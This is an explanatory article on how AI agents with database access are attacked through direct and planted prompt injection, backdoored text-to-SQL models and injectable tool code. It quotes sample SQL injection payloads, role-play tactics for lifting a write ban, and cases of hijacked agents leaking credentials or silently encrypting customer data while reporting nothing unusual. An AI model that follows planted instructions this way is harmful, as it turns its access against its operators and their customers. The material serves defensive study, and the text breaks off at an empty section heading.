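# SQL injection and graph reconnaissance through AI agents with database access

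## What a data agent is and what injection means

A data agent is a language model that answers requests by writing and running database queries, reading each result before taking its next step. A sales manager who knows no query language can ask it for last quarter's anomalies by region and get back a chart or a short report. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) lists Databricks Genie, Snowflake Cortex and Google's BigQuery among the commercial platforms that already have data agents, and DB-GPT among the open-source ones.

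The agent writes its queries in response to text, some of which may come from people who want to harm the company. This makes two attacks possible, both through the agent's ordinary query loop. An attacker can make the agent run SQL (the standard language for querying tables) that the company never intended, exposing, altering or destroying its records. An attacker can also use the agent to map a graph database, which stores things and the connections between them, learning from successive answers how the database is organised and which paths lead to its important entries.

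### One harmless question

LangChain is a popular framework that connects language models to other software. Its tutorial *Build a SQL agent* includes the full record of one run, in which an agent queries a sample database to find which genre has the longest tracks on average. The database has eleven tables and represents an imaginary digital media store.

The program puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the question. They tell the model to look at the list of tables first, ask for at most five rows and issue no statement that changes data. The model then produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a function in the program and gives its input. This first call requests the list of tables. The program runs the function and adds the eleven table names to the text given to the model. A second call fetches the schema (the definition of the columns and their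 types) for two of the tables, Track and Genre, along with three sample rows from each.

The model can now write its query, which joins the two tables, averages the track lengths within each genre and keeps the five genres with the longest averages. The agent first passes the query to a checker, which is the same model with a different prompt and a list of common mistakes to look for. Another tool call then runs the query. The database returns five rows, the program adds them to the text, and the model answers that "Sci Fi & Fantasy" has the longest average track length, at about 2.9 million milliseconds, or 48 minutes. If the database had returned an error, the program would have added the error message to the text in the same way, and the model would have tried again.

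Nothing went wrong in this run, but some of its details determine what an attacker could do. The ban on changing data is a sentence in the prompt, and the function that runs queries passes on whatever string the model produces. The checker's list covers mistakes such as badly chosen join columns, but not whether the person asking is allowed to see the answer. LangChain labels these tools a demonstration, unfit for production. It advises developers to restrict the database connection's permissions as much as possible, and expects this to reduce the risk but not remove it.

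The sample rows show the model some of the table's contents before it writes any query. In a media store these might be song titles, but in a table of customer messages they would be text written by strangers.

The tutorial's database is a local file that needs no login. A company's agent has to sign in, and the convenient way is through a service account, a shared database login that an application uses on behalf of all its users. The agent's queries then run as the same database user, no matter who typed the question. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a test job marketplace with a chatbot whose database login could access every table and run any type of SQL statement.

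Pedro and colleagues also analyze a simpler LangChain design that allows one query per question. The program fills a template with the schema and the user's question and sends it to the model, which completes it with a query. The program runs the query, then sends the model a second request containing the entire first prompt, the query and the returned rows. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the user's words and data from the database as one continuous piece of text.

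### Three kinds of store

Suppose a firm provides technical support to other businesses, and both its staff and its customers can ask a data agent questions. A customer, Harlow Dental, reports that its card reader will not pair. A staff member asks the agent which support requests Harlow Dental has open, whether there is a known fix and who manages the account. The information needed to answer is stored in three places.

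The tickets sit in a relational store, a database of tables queried in SQL. Tickets from all customers share one table, which makes each customer a tenant, one among several whose data lie in the same database. The agent gets Harlow Dental's open tickets with a query like this:

```sql
SELECT ticket_id, subject, body FROM tickets
WHERE customer_id = 4182 AND status = 'open';
```

The condition on `customer_id` is all that separates Harlow Dental's tickets from everybody else's in this query, and the model wrote that condition.

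Help articles sit in a vector store, which holds texts as lists of numbers (embeddings) and returns those closest in meaning to a query. The program turns the question into an embedding of its own, and the store ranks the articles by their distance from it. In pgvector, an extension that adds such searches to the PostgreSQL database, the operator `<->` measures ordinary straight-line distance, as Apache Cloudberry's *pgvector search* explains. With three numbers standing in for the hundreds or more of a real embedding, the search looks like this:

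```sql
SELECT title, body FROM help_articles
ORDER BY embedding <-> '[0.12, -0.40, 0.88]' LIMIT 5;
```

This search only ranks articles by distance. It has no SQL condition to exclude rows that don't match, so it returns the five nearest articles however far away they are.

The third store is a graph store, a database of nodes and typed relationships between them. The firm keeps its customers, accounts, devices and staff there. Many graph stores use the query language Cypher, in which parentheses stand for nodes and arrows for relationships:

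```
MATCH (:Customer {name: 'Harlow Dental'})-[:HOLDS]->(a:Account)
      <-[:MANAGES]-(s:Staff)
RETURN a.number, s.name
```

The query describes a pattern in which a customer holds an account that a staff member manages, and the database finds every match in the graph. Neo4j's *Patterns*, part of the documentation for a widely used graph database, says that a single node or relationship typically holds very little information and that the value lies in how they connect. An attacker would likewise learn much more from finding that an employee manages forty accounts and shares a device with an administrator than from the employee's name alone.

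A unified data environment is one in which a single agent can reach all three kinds of store. Some companies give the agent a separate tool for each store, while others use a single engine. For example, Google Cloud's documentation describes vector search inside AlloyDB, its PostgreSQL-compatible database, where one SQL statement can turn text into an embedding and compare it with stored embeddings.

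### SQL injection and its cure

SQL injection is an attack in which text supplied by an outsider changes what an SQL statement does. It is far older than language models. The textbook case in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, from a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, is a program that looks up an account balance by customer name. The developer has written most of the statement and the program pastes the visitor's input onto the end. Suppose that it puts the input between quotation marks. A visitor who types `tom` gets Tom's balance. A visitor who types `tom' or '1'='1` turns the statement into this:

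```sql
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data
WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
```

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, so the text after it becomes part of the SQL query. Since `'1'='1'` is true for every row, the database returns every balance in the table.

A parameterised query prevents this injection. The developer writes the statement with a placeholder, `WHERE user_name = ?`, and the program sends the input separately. PostgreSQL's *PREPARE* shows why this works. When the program prepares the statement, the database parses and analyses it, working out which tables and columns it uses and what its conditions are. The values arrive only when the program executes the prepared statement. By then the placeholder can only be a value to compare with a name, so no input can turn it into a second condition, and the developer does not have to foresee what an attacker might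 type. If the input is `tom' or '1'='1`, the database looks for a customer with exactly that name and finds none.

A placeholder can stand for a value, but not for a table name, column name or sort direction. For those, OWASP recommends that the program choose from a short list of permitted words, and GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) gives developers a similar warning. Developers also still forget to use placeholders where they do work. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command ('SQL Injection')*, a page in a public catalogue of software flaws, links 27,427 vulnerabilities to this class. In an entry from October 2026, a logged-in user with few rights could extract sensitive information from the business software ERPNext. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists 15.119.1 and 16.32.0 as the repaired versions.

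Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection by forcing the developer to define all the SQL first and pass in the values later, according to OWASP. A data agent reverses that order. The model writes the whole statement, table names included, after the user asks a question, so there is no fixed statement to hold placeholders. An attack also need not contain a stray quotation mark that a filter could catch. If somebody persuades the support firm's agent to fetch another customer's tickets, the resulting query is well-formed SQL that differs from a legitimate one only in the customer number. A developer could restore the old order by writing a set of parameterised queries in advance and letting the model only choose one and fill in the values. This would protect the structure of each statement, but the agent could answer a narrower range of questions, and the model could still fill in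 the wrong customer number.

### Prompt injection

An attacker can inject SQL through a data agent with an ordinary sentence instead of a stray quotation mark. Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it came from someone with no right to instruct it. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent and indirect when the text arrives in retrieved data. Pedro and colleagues call it prompt-to-SQL injection when the result is an SQL statement of the attacker's choosing, and they demonstrated it by both routes.

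In the support firm, a direct injection comes from a customer who opens the chat window and claims to be an administrator. An indirect injection comes through the tickets table. An outsider files a ticket that contains a plausible complaint and, somewhere below it, a request addressed to any AI system that might process the ticket. The request has no effect until some days later, when a staff member asks the agent to summarise the open tickets. The agent runs a legitimate query, and the ticket's text becomes part of the model's input. If the model follows the request, it may run another query with all the agent's rights, whereas a chatbot without tools could only write something misleading.

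In both SQL injection and prompt injection, data gets treated as an instruction, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues against expecting prompt injection to have a similar cure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, first explains why older attacks of this family have real remedies. In a database, an instruction is something the engine does, and data is something a query stores or uses. The machine already processes the two differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. David C interprets other remedies in the same way, including an ARM processor feature that tags each region of memory with its purpose.

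David C finds no such difference to enforce inside a language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, which includes the developer's rules and the stranger's ticket alike. Developers can train a model to prioritize instructions from the proper source, mark off the retrieved passages, or run a detector over them. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the technology itself lacks. He recommends some of them because they can make attacks harder, but he warns against any product whose maker claims that it stops prompt injection. He is especially wary of filters for known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

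David C argues from how models work and concludes that there is "a good chance" that prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query. He does not prove that no future design could have one. His claim that websites now rarely suffer from SQL injection is weaker, given entries like the one for ERPNext. But the ERPNext flaw also illustrates his contrast between the two problems, because its developers knew what kind of mistake they had made and could release a version without it. A company whose agent has followed instructions in a ticket can make a repeat less likely, but it cannot install a version of the model that is immune.

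The argument also applies only to the model. The program around the model and the database behind it are ordinary software, and both can enforce a rule regardless of the model's input. David C therefore emphasizes fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and suggests that a company that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not have a good use for a language model. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 is similar. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, it calls for sandboxing, human oversight and tight access control to limit the damage when an agent misbehaves.

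### The confused deputy

David C proposes thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own permissions on their behalf. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988).

The company had a compiler, a program that translates source code, which any customer could run. The operators gave the compiler the right to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered that name. The customer had no right to access the file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the debugging output to overwrite the billing information.

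Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's design. It had authority from both the customer who ran it and the operators who installed it, but no way to specify which authority it was using for a given file. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the operators granted the extra right. He favoured a redesign in which the customer hands over a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so a customer who cannot open the billing file has no token for it.

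The service account puts a data agent in the same position as Hardy's compiler. The agent acts for a customer who is allowed to see only one tenant's tickets, but it uses a login that gives access to all of them. Wang and colleagues list this mismatch as one of the ways databases differ from the documents and web pages that other agents read. In joint guidance from May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies, including the NCSC, apply Hardy's term "confused deputy" to cases where a user with few privileges manipulates an AI agent with many. They add that because the agent acts under its own trusted identity, the audit log looks legitimate and the company takes longer to notice.

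An agent's actions are harder to attribute than the compiler's. A programmer could read the compiler's code, find each place where it wrote a file, and determine whether that write served the customer or the operators. A language model's query may draw on the system prompt, the user's question and a sentence in a ticket, and the SQL contains nothing the database could use to distinguish their influence.

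### Who the attacker is

Wang and colleagues set out a threat model (a statement of who attacks and with what means) that fits the support firm well. One attacker is a hostile user who types to the agent. In their setting, this is an employee or someone who has taken over an employee's account, while in Pedro and colleagues' setting it is any visitor with a web browser. The other is an outsider who can only supply data the agent later reads, such as the author of a ticket. Neither can change the model, the code around it, the access rules or the database system. They can act only through prompts or data, although they may well exploit a mistake the developers have already made in the code.

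Attackers may want to read private records or change them, the two aims that Pedro and colleagues study. Wang and colleagues add two more: making the agent give wrong answers and running up its costs with expensive queries.

An attacker at the chat window can refine an attack by trial and error. Pedro and colleagues assume that their attacker starts without the source code or the schema, and describe how a user gets around this by asking about the tables, trying a request, reading the reply and rewording the request. The outsider sees no replies unless the agent writes something where the outsider can read it, and so has to guess wording that will work on the first attempt. But the outsider needs no access to the agent. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues study require no collusion with a user, because the outsider plants the text and an honest employee triggers it with an ordinary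 question.

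## How prompts and stored text make an agent write harmful SQL

Attackers can type to the agent or plant text for it to read. Either way, they have to learn what the database contains, get the model to write the SQL statement they want, and get the program to run it. Pedro and colleagues, who describe their work as the first study of prompt-to-SQL injection, tried this on their test job marketplace with models from 2023. Other researchers have since attacked newer models, commercial products and copies of realistic business systems.

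### Three steps to a harmful statement

The job marketplace has two tables. One holds each user's name, description, email address and phone number. The other holds job postings, each with a title, description, company, location, salary and the ID of the user who posted it. An attacker who wants email addresses must first find out that the database has a column for them. The program puts the schema in the model's prompt, and neither LangChain nor LlamaIndex, a similar framework, had any measure to stop the model from repeating it. The attacker could therefore ask which tables there were, how they were related and what type of data each column held.

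An attacker does not always need to know the exact table and column names. In one test, the attacker described a change to the records in plain English, and the model chose the table and columns and wrote the SQL.

Steering the model is harder. Its makers may have trained it to refuse requests that look harmful, and the application's developer may have added restrictions to the prompt. The same wording can also work once and fail the next time. Even if the model writes the harmful statement, the database will reject it unless it is valid SQL.

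The last step takes no effort in a basic design, because the program runs whatever the model writes. Suppose that user 5 persuades the chatbot to look up user 2's email address:

```sql
SELECT email FROM users WHERE user_id = 2;
```

This query would be legitimate if user 2 had made the request. Conventional defences against SQL injection can't flag it because they look for outside input that has altered a developer's template. Pedro and colleagues rejected these defences because there is no template to check when a model writes plain SQL.

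Parameterised queries don't protect an agent when the model writes the whole SQL statement after the attacker's text arrives. Having the database prepare the finished statement before running it wouldn't help, because the attacker would already have chosen that statement. Pedro and colleagues therefore advise developers to replace model-written SQL with parameterised queries or fixed program functions. The agent's tools also still need placeholders wherever their code inserts a value from the model into a statement.

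### Direct requests

Pedro and colleagues developed seven attacks and ran each one 20 times on a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. Where possible, they tested both of LangChain's designs, a simple one that allows one query per question and an agent that can run several.

The first three attacks used LangChain's default prompt, which had no rules about who could see or change the data. In one, the attacker gave the chatbot an SQL command to delete the table of users. In another, the attacker asked it in plain English to change some records, and in the third, the attacker asked for the entire contents of the users table. The chatbot complied every time. This is unsurprising, because the prompt didn't tell the model to refuse, but it shows the risk of connecting the default chatbot to a database login with full rights.

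The researchers then added restrictions to the prompt, starting with a ban on any statement that modifies the database, much like the one in LangChain's current tutorial. The attack failed when the attacker told the chatbot to ignore its instructions and delete the table. It succeeded in all 20 runs when the attacker also asked the chatbot to act as a database assistant that was allowed to run any SQL.

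Another restriction was an instruction to the model to return only data belonging to the user who was asking. The program inserted the logged-in user's ID into the prompt. This stopped some attacks, but when the attacker claimed to be user 2 and asked for "my" email address, the chatbot gave out user 2's address. The login system had identified the attacker correctly, but the model received the ID only as text, which the attacker could contradict.

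These restrictions were fairly simple, and Pedro and colleagues accept that a more elaborate prompt might resist attacks better. But they know of no way to write one that is provably secure against every input. Even if a developer tries a hundred attacks and they all fail, a differently worded one might succeed.

### Text planted in a record

Anyone can post a job in the marketplace, and the chatbot reads the descriptions when other users ask about vacancies. Pedro and colleagues planted a description that said the real answer to the user's question was that there were no jobs. In the single-query design, the chatbot told the user this in all 20 runs. The agent did so in 12 of 20. In the other eight, it either left out the planted posting or listed it with the rest.

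This 60% was the only rate below 100% in the tests. The agent wrote the correct query and only its answer was false, so the attack was not strictly a prompt-to-SQL injection. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to change the SQL itself through planted text.

### The Supabase demonstration

In 2025, researchers at the AI security company General Analysis used planted text to steal data through the MCP server of Supabase, a platform that provides developers with PostgreSQL databases. An MCP server is a program that gives a model tools, such as "run this query", through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. The model in this attack was working inside Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent.

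Willison (2025) quotes the researchers' account of the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. An attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent to read the `integration_tokens` table, which holds private credentials, and add the contents to the ticket as a new message. Later, a developer asks Cursor to list the latest tickets. The agent reads the ticket, queries the credentials table and inserts the results into the table of support messages. The attacker then opens the ticket and reads them.

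Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes the very different rights of the three parties that handle this ticket. The customer's database role can only create that customer's own tickets and messages. A human support worker can read and answer tickets but can't access sensitive tables, so the planted message would do little harm if nobody else read it. The developer's agent uses `service_role`, which can run any SQL on any table and bypasses row-level security, the rules that limit which rows each user can see or change. The attacker needed something with that role to read the ticket, and an everyday request from the developer was enough to make the agent do so.

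Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that may contain hostile instructions, and a way to send data back to the attacker. Such attacks usually require several MCP servers, but Supabase's server provided all three by itself. Willison notes that its read-only setting would have removed the third, because the agent could not have written the credentials into the ticket. Supabase's documentation already recommended that setting, but he wanted much more explicit warnings about prompt injection.

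In its September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, Supabase accepts that connecting an agent to any company's live production database without further safeguards can leak data. It disputes that its MCP server bypasses row-level security, which it says remains fully enforced, but adds that the server may operate with higher privileges, "as was this case". Both accounts can be true, because the row-level rules were still in the database but did not apply to the account the agent was using. They therefore would not have protected the customer whose credentials leaked.

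Supabase also reports that no customer was known to have suffered a leak through MCP by that date. General Analysis had demonstrated the attack in a database set up for the purpose, which does not show how often anyone tries it. Cursor and similar programs normally ask the developer to approve each tool call, giving them a chance to notice a query on a credentials table. Supabase recommends keeping that check on, but expects developers to tire of it and warns that part of a call may be off screen when they approve it.

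Supabase's engineers had already wrapped query results in warnings against following any commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous text. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The company concluded that developers should never connect AI agents directly to production data, and should use development copies or anonymised data instead.

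### Return-to-tool attacks

In 2026, researchers at TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, named this kind of attack return-to-tool. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, Park defines it as a form of indirect prompt injection in which the planted instruction makes an agent use its authorised tools against the person or company it works for. Park compares it to return-oriented programming, an older technique for attackers who cannot get their own code onto a machine. They make the machine run fragments of code already in a program, in a harmful order. In a return-to-tool attack, the agent's approved tools are the fragments, and the planted text determines the order.

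TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* describes three cases, all in test systems that the researchers built. The first resembles the Supabase demonstration, but its MCP server was supposed to allow only reads. A support agent reads tickets from a PostgreSQL database, which also has separate tables for access tokens hidden from customers and comments that customers can see. The researchers submitted a ticket worded like an internal procedure. The agent read every token with one query and copied them into the ticket's comments with another.

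The second query succeeded because a flaw in the server's code let a statement escape read-only mode. The server was Anthropic's reference implementation for PostgreSQL, which is now archived. Datadog Security Labs disclosed the flaw in August 2025 and names a fork by Zed Industries as the repaired version for anyone who cannot switch to another server. Docker confirmed the problem in January 2026 and later removed the vulnerable image, which people had downloaded more than 100,000 times. According to Supabase, its read-only mode instead runs the SQL as a database user without write access, so PostgreSQL itself refuses the change.

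TrendAI presents the case as an old flaw that was harmless until an AI agent was involved. That is a slightly odd way to describe a flaw in an MCP server, whose whole purpose is to connect models to databases. But TrendAI's point about combining weaknesses is sound. The agent connected a planted ticket, which needed a way to write to the database, with a flaw that was of little use to an outsider who couldn't send the server a query.

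In another case, the attack begins with an image instead of a ticket. Banks ask new customers for a passport, and the researchers built a system that extracts the name, date of birth and other fields from an uploaded image, stores them in a database and shows them to the customer for confirmation. The customer can see only their own record, but the agent that extracts the fields can read and write the whole database. After the researchers put instructions in the passport image, the agent copied other customers' passport details into a field of the attacker's own record, and the confirmation page displayed them.

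The planted text described the attacker's desired result in the language of routine document processing. It named no tool and contained no SQL, and the agent worked out which queries would produce the result. The attacker did not have to know the schema, so the first of the three steps was unnecessary. A filter that searches uploaded documents for SQL would not have detected the planted text.

To test how widely the passport attack worked, TrendAI generated 200 planted texts and tried each on 13 models, for 2,600 runs in all. For most of the major vendors, at least one model leaked some or all of the requested data in response to at least one text, so the weakness is not specific to one company's model. However, a single partial leak in hundreds of runs would be enough to count a vendor, so the result doesn't measure how likely a given attempt is to work.

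### Changing data and hiding the change

An agent that can run several queries per question can also hide an attack from the user. Pedro and colleagues demonstrated this with another planted job posting. When an innocent user asks the chatbot about jobs, the agent reads the posting, and its text makes the agent run an `UPDATE` statement that replaces a chosen victim's email address with the attacker's. The agent then runs an ordinary `SELECT` and answers the original question, so the user sees nothing unusual. The attacker can take over the victim's account by requesting a new password, which the site will send to the attacker's address. The attack succeeded in all 20 runs. It could not work in the design that allows only one query per question, because the agent needs one query to read the posting and at least one more to make the change.

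TrendAI used the same sequence to do much more damage. In its test company, an unsupervised agent ran at regular intervals, read the newest support ticket and assigned it a priority. The researchers submitted a ticket with instructions in its description. The agent turned on PostgreSQL's encryption functions and encrypted every email address in the customer table with a passphrase the researchers had chosen. It then assigned the ticket a priority as usual.

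Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords until the company recovered the passphrase or restored the affected rows. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* reproduces the agent's report, which mentioned only the ticket's new priority. The developers had told the agent not to explain its database operations. This was meant to keep its messages short, but it also hid the attack from the operator. The database's logs would show the encryption, but under the agent's account.

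The researchers wrote the ticket with ChatGPT's help and needed seven versions before one worked reliably. They reproduced the attack on six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and in three agent programs. TrendAI expects newer models to refuse some wordings of the ticket, but argues that attackers will find others for as long as agents read untrusted text and have access to important data.

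Return-to-tool, which Park calls a new class of attack, is a new name for the method already used to hijack an email address. In that attack, an agent read a planted record, used its own approved access to make a harmful write, and gave an innocent-looking answer. The TrendAI cases add evidence that this works on later models, through uploaded documents as well as database records, and that one planted text can affect every customer at once. They do not support the subtitle of Part I, "Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised", because the researchers attacked systems they had built themselves.

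### Success rates on the 2023 models

The full set of results from the job marketplace is below. The percentages are shares of 20 runs.

| Attack | How it reaches the model | One query per question | Several queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Direct request, no restrictions | 100% | 100% |
| Change records | Direct request, no restrictions | 100% | 100% |
| Copy out a table | Direct request, no restrictions | 100% | 100% |
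| Get around a ban on writing | Direct request | 100% | 100% |
| Get around a ban on reading others' data | Direct request | 100% | 100% |
| Make the chatbot give a false answer | Planted text | 100% | 60% |
| Change an email address and hide it | Planted text | Not possible | 100% |

Pedro and colleagues measured these rates by refining each attack until it worked and then repeating it with the model's randomness set to its minimum. A rate of 100% therefore means that a successful attack worked every time they repeated it, not that every attempt by every attacker would succeed. The table also omits the failed first attempt to get around the ban on writing. The results are still bad news for developers, because an attacker who finds one working prompt can use it again.

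The attacks also worked on models other than GPT-3.5. Pedro and colleagues tried the four attacks that involve restrictions or planted text on seven models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. Five of the models were reliable enough to run both designs, and all five were vulnerable to all four attacks. Llama 2 and PaLM 2 only partly completed the hidden email change. They altered the address, but then either revealed the attack in their answer or kept repeating the update without answering. The researchers attributed this to difficulty following complicated instructions, not to the models detecting the attack. The other two models, Guanaco and Tulu, made too many mistakes to work as agents, but they were vulnerable in the simpler design wherever they ran stably enough to test.

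GPT-4 was the most resistant model and required more complex prompts, which often confused the weaker models. A better model was therefore harder to trick but also better at carrying out a long planted instruction.

The researchers had built their own test application, which could have been unusually weak, so they also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications from GitHub. The analysts practised on the job marketplace and then had up to three hours per application. The researchers installed every application locally to avoid attacking live services. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 applicable combinations of application, model and attack. The exception was the hidden multi-step change in one application running GPT-3.5, which also crashed occasionally for unrelated reasons.

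The 23 combinations leave out attacks that an application's design made impossible, however the analysts worded their prompts. One application's code rejected every SQL statement that would write to the database, which ruled out both the attack on the writing ban and the hidden change. Another ran exactly one query per question, which also ruled out the hidden change. None of the five had a rule against reading other users' data, so attacks that bypass such a rule did not apply.

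Pedro and colleagues then tried to automate the analysts' work. They collected 361 prompts, 75 of them successful, generated variations, and trained a model on the results. Given 40 attempts per attack, the model succeeded in 11 of the same 23 combinations, mostly against GPT-3.5. The attacking model was small even by the standards of the time and had few examples to learn from, so the result is better read as an early demonstration than as an estimate of what automated attacks can do now.

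### Success rates on newer models

*Data Agents Under Attack*, from June 2026, is a better guide to current systems. Wang and colleagues tested four open-source data agents (DB-GPT, DataInterpreter, DeepAnalyze and LAMBDA) and two commercial products, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. They defined 14 attack techniques and had a language model write 25 attacks for each, 350 in total. Each set of 25 had five basic designs, each adapted to five company databases so that the text mentioned real tables and columns. They did not adjust the wording in response to the results.

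Five of the systems faced all 350 attacks. BigQuery faced 275, because it supports only SQL and three techniques could not apply to it. The researchers repeated the full set on DB-GPT with three other models in place of its usual one. That makes 3,075 tests, or one run per attack in each configuration.

One technique, query injection, is a form of prompt-to-SQL injection in which the attacker plants SQL in text the agent will read, such as a table cell or a comment describing a column. The agent retrieves the SQL during an ordinary analysis and includes it in its next query. The results for this technique are below, with the number of successes calculated from the published percentages.

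| System | Model | Successes out of 25 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DB-GPT | GPT-5.2 | 12 | 48% |
| DB-GPT | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 44% |
| DB-GPT | Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 24% |
| DB-GPT | DeepSeek V3.2 | 6 | 24% |
| BigQuery | Google's product | 6 | 24% |
| Databricks Genie | Databricks' product | 0 | 0% |

An attack counts as a success here if it has any unauthorised effect. Wang and colleagues grade the effects by "blast radius", starting at level 0, where nothing happens. At level 1 the effect is limited to a single response, at level 2 it lasts for the rest of the session, at level 3 it reaches the container in which the agent runs, and at level 4 it reaches the host machine, the network or files outside the agent's workspace. Level 1 is enough for a success, so the 48% for GPT-5.2 could include anything from one improper answer to an effect on the host machine.

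The published breakdown by level of impact combines query injection with five other techniques for making an agent break its rules. For DB-GPT with DeepSeek V3.2, 59% of those 150 attacks had no effect, 11% affected one response, 19% affected the rest of the session, and 11% reached the container but did not get out of it. Most of the successful attacks therefore went beyond a single response.

With only 25 attacks per technique, the differences between models are uncertain, so the table doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash is twice as safe as GPT-5.2. A standard 95% confidence interval is about 30% to 67% for 12 successes out of 25, and about 11% to 43% for 6 out of 25. These ranges overlap, and they are probably too narrow, because the 25 attacks are variations on five designs, and attacks that share a design are likely to succeed or fail together.

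The models ranked differently under other techniques. In one, the attacker asks a long series of harmless questions until the model loses track of its rules, then makes a request it would have refused at the start. On DB-GPT this succeeded in 44% of attempts with DeepSeek V3.2, 28% with Gemini 3 Flash, and 12% with both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another, the attacker plants text that misstates who the user is or what the user may see, as in the example where the attacker claimed to be user 2. This worked in 24% of attempts with DeepSeek V3.2, 16% with GPT-5.2, 4% with Gemini 3 Flash and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the model shifts the risk from one technique to another without removing it.

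Databricks had the best result for query injection, with no successful attacks in 25 attempts. In many of those attempts the agent cited the policy it had to follow, which is some evidence of real protection. But if attacks truly succeeded 11% of the time, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no successes in 25 attempts. The researchers tested Databricks in May 2026 under its default settings, and either the product or the attacks may have changed since. Databricks did badly when the researchers planted false evidence to make it report a wrong figure. It produced roughly the figure they wanted in 80% of attempts with each of two techniques.

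A system can also score zero without being protected. DeepAnalyze had no successful query injections either, yet it was among the most exposed systems overall. Its small model has weaker safety training than the others, and it runs generated code without a sandbox. DataInterpreter scored low on many techniques because it often failed to connect the task to the database, and in those cases the planted text had no effect.

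The two studies measured different things, so the gap between the 24% to 48% success rates on DB-GPT and the near-perfect rates on the job marketplace doesn't show that models have become much safer. Pedro and colleagues repeated attacks that they had already made to work, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote attacks in advance and tried each one once. A patient attacker would be somewhere between the two. If each planted text had an independent 24% chance of working, an outsider who submitted five different tickets would have about a 75% chance of at least one success. The chances are not actually independent, and five strange tickets might attract attention, but a company can't rely on most attempts failing when a single success may be enough.

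### Backdoored text-to-SQL models

The attacks so far all work on an unaltered model, but an attacker could also corrupt the model before the company starts using it. Some companies use a text-to-SQL model, trained specifically to translate questions into queries. An attacker who slips examples into its training data, or publishes an altered copy for others to download, may make it write correct SQL for ordinary questions and harmful SQL whenever a particular trigger appears. Researchers call this a backdoor.

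If a model has a backdoor, an attacker only needs to get the trigger into a question, rather than find a prompt that makes the model write harmful SQL. The trigger could be an unusual word or character that means nothing to a human reader, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions may miss it. Testing the model on normal questions would not reveal the backdoor either, because the model answers those correctly.

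Wang and colleagues cite research on these backdoors as separate work. Their threat model excludes tampering with the model, so the success rates above do not include this risk. It matters most for companies that train a model on outside data or download one from a source they cannot check. The harmful query still has to go through the program and the database, however. If the login has no right to read the credentials table, the database will refuse the query, whether it resulted from a malicious support ticket or from corrupted training.

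## How flaws in the tool code let SQL injection through

One defence against prompt-to-SQL injection is to stop the model from writing SQL. The agent instead gets a set of narrow tools, such as "look up a device" or "list the columns of a table", and the model only fills in an argument like a serial number, a table name or a filter. Pedro and colleagues recommend roughly this design. But it is only as safe as the code inside each tool. In several popular products, that code pasted the argument straight into an SQL string, which allowed ordinary SQL injection when the model filled in the argument with an attacker's text.

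### A device lookup

Suppose the support firm gives its agent a tool that finds a device by its serial number. The developer writes this Python function:

```python
def find_device(serial):
    return db.run(f"SELECT model, status FROM devices WHERE serial = '{serial}'")
```

When Harlow Dental reports that card reader CR-2291 won't pair, the model calls the function with `CR-2291`, and the function puts it between the quotation marks. If a customer gives a "serial number" that contains a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the model may copy that too. If it does, the injection works as it would on a website. The customer doesn't need to persuade the model to break a rule, because the model is supposed to copy serial numbers from messages. The text could also arrive in a ticket that a staff member asks the agent to look into.

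The table compares this with SQL that the model writes itself.

| | The model writes the SQL | The tool's code pastes in an argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the statement | The model, after reading the attacker's text | The developer, in advance, with a gap for the argument |
| What the attacker controls | Wording that may lead the model to write any statement | The text in the gap, which can spill into the rest of the statement |
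| What the database receives | A well-formed query that may look legitimate | A query with parts that the developer never wrote |
| Which repair works | Limits outside the model, such as fewer rights for the login | A placeholder for a value, an allow-list for a name |

A pasted argument is the easier problem to fix, because the developer's statement exists before the attacker's text arrives. A parameterised query therefore works here too:

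```python
def find_device(serial):
    return db.run("SELECT model, status FROM devices WHERE serial = ?", [serial])
```

If an argument should always be a number, such as a ticket ID, the code can also convert it to an integer and reject anything that won't convert. Neither measure checks whether the device or ticket belongs to the customer who is asking, so the tool needs a separate check for that.

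### The table-schema tool in AnythingLLM

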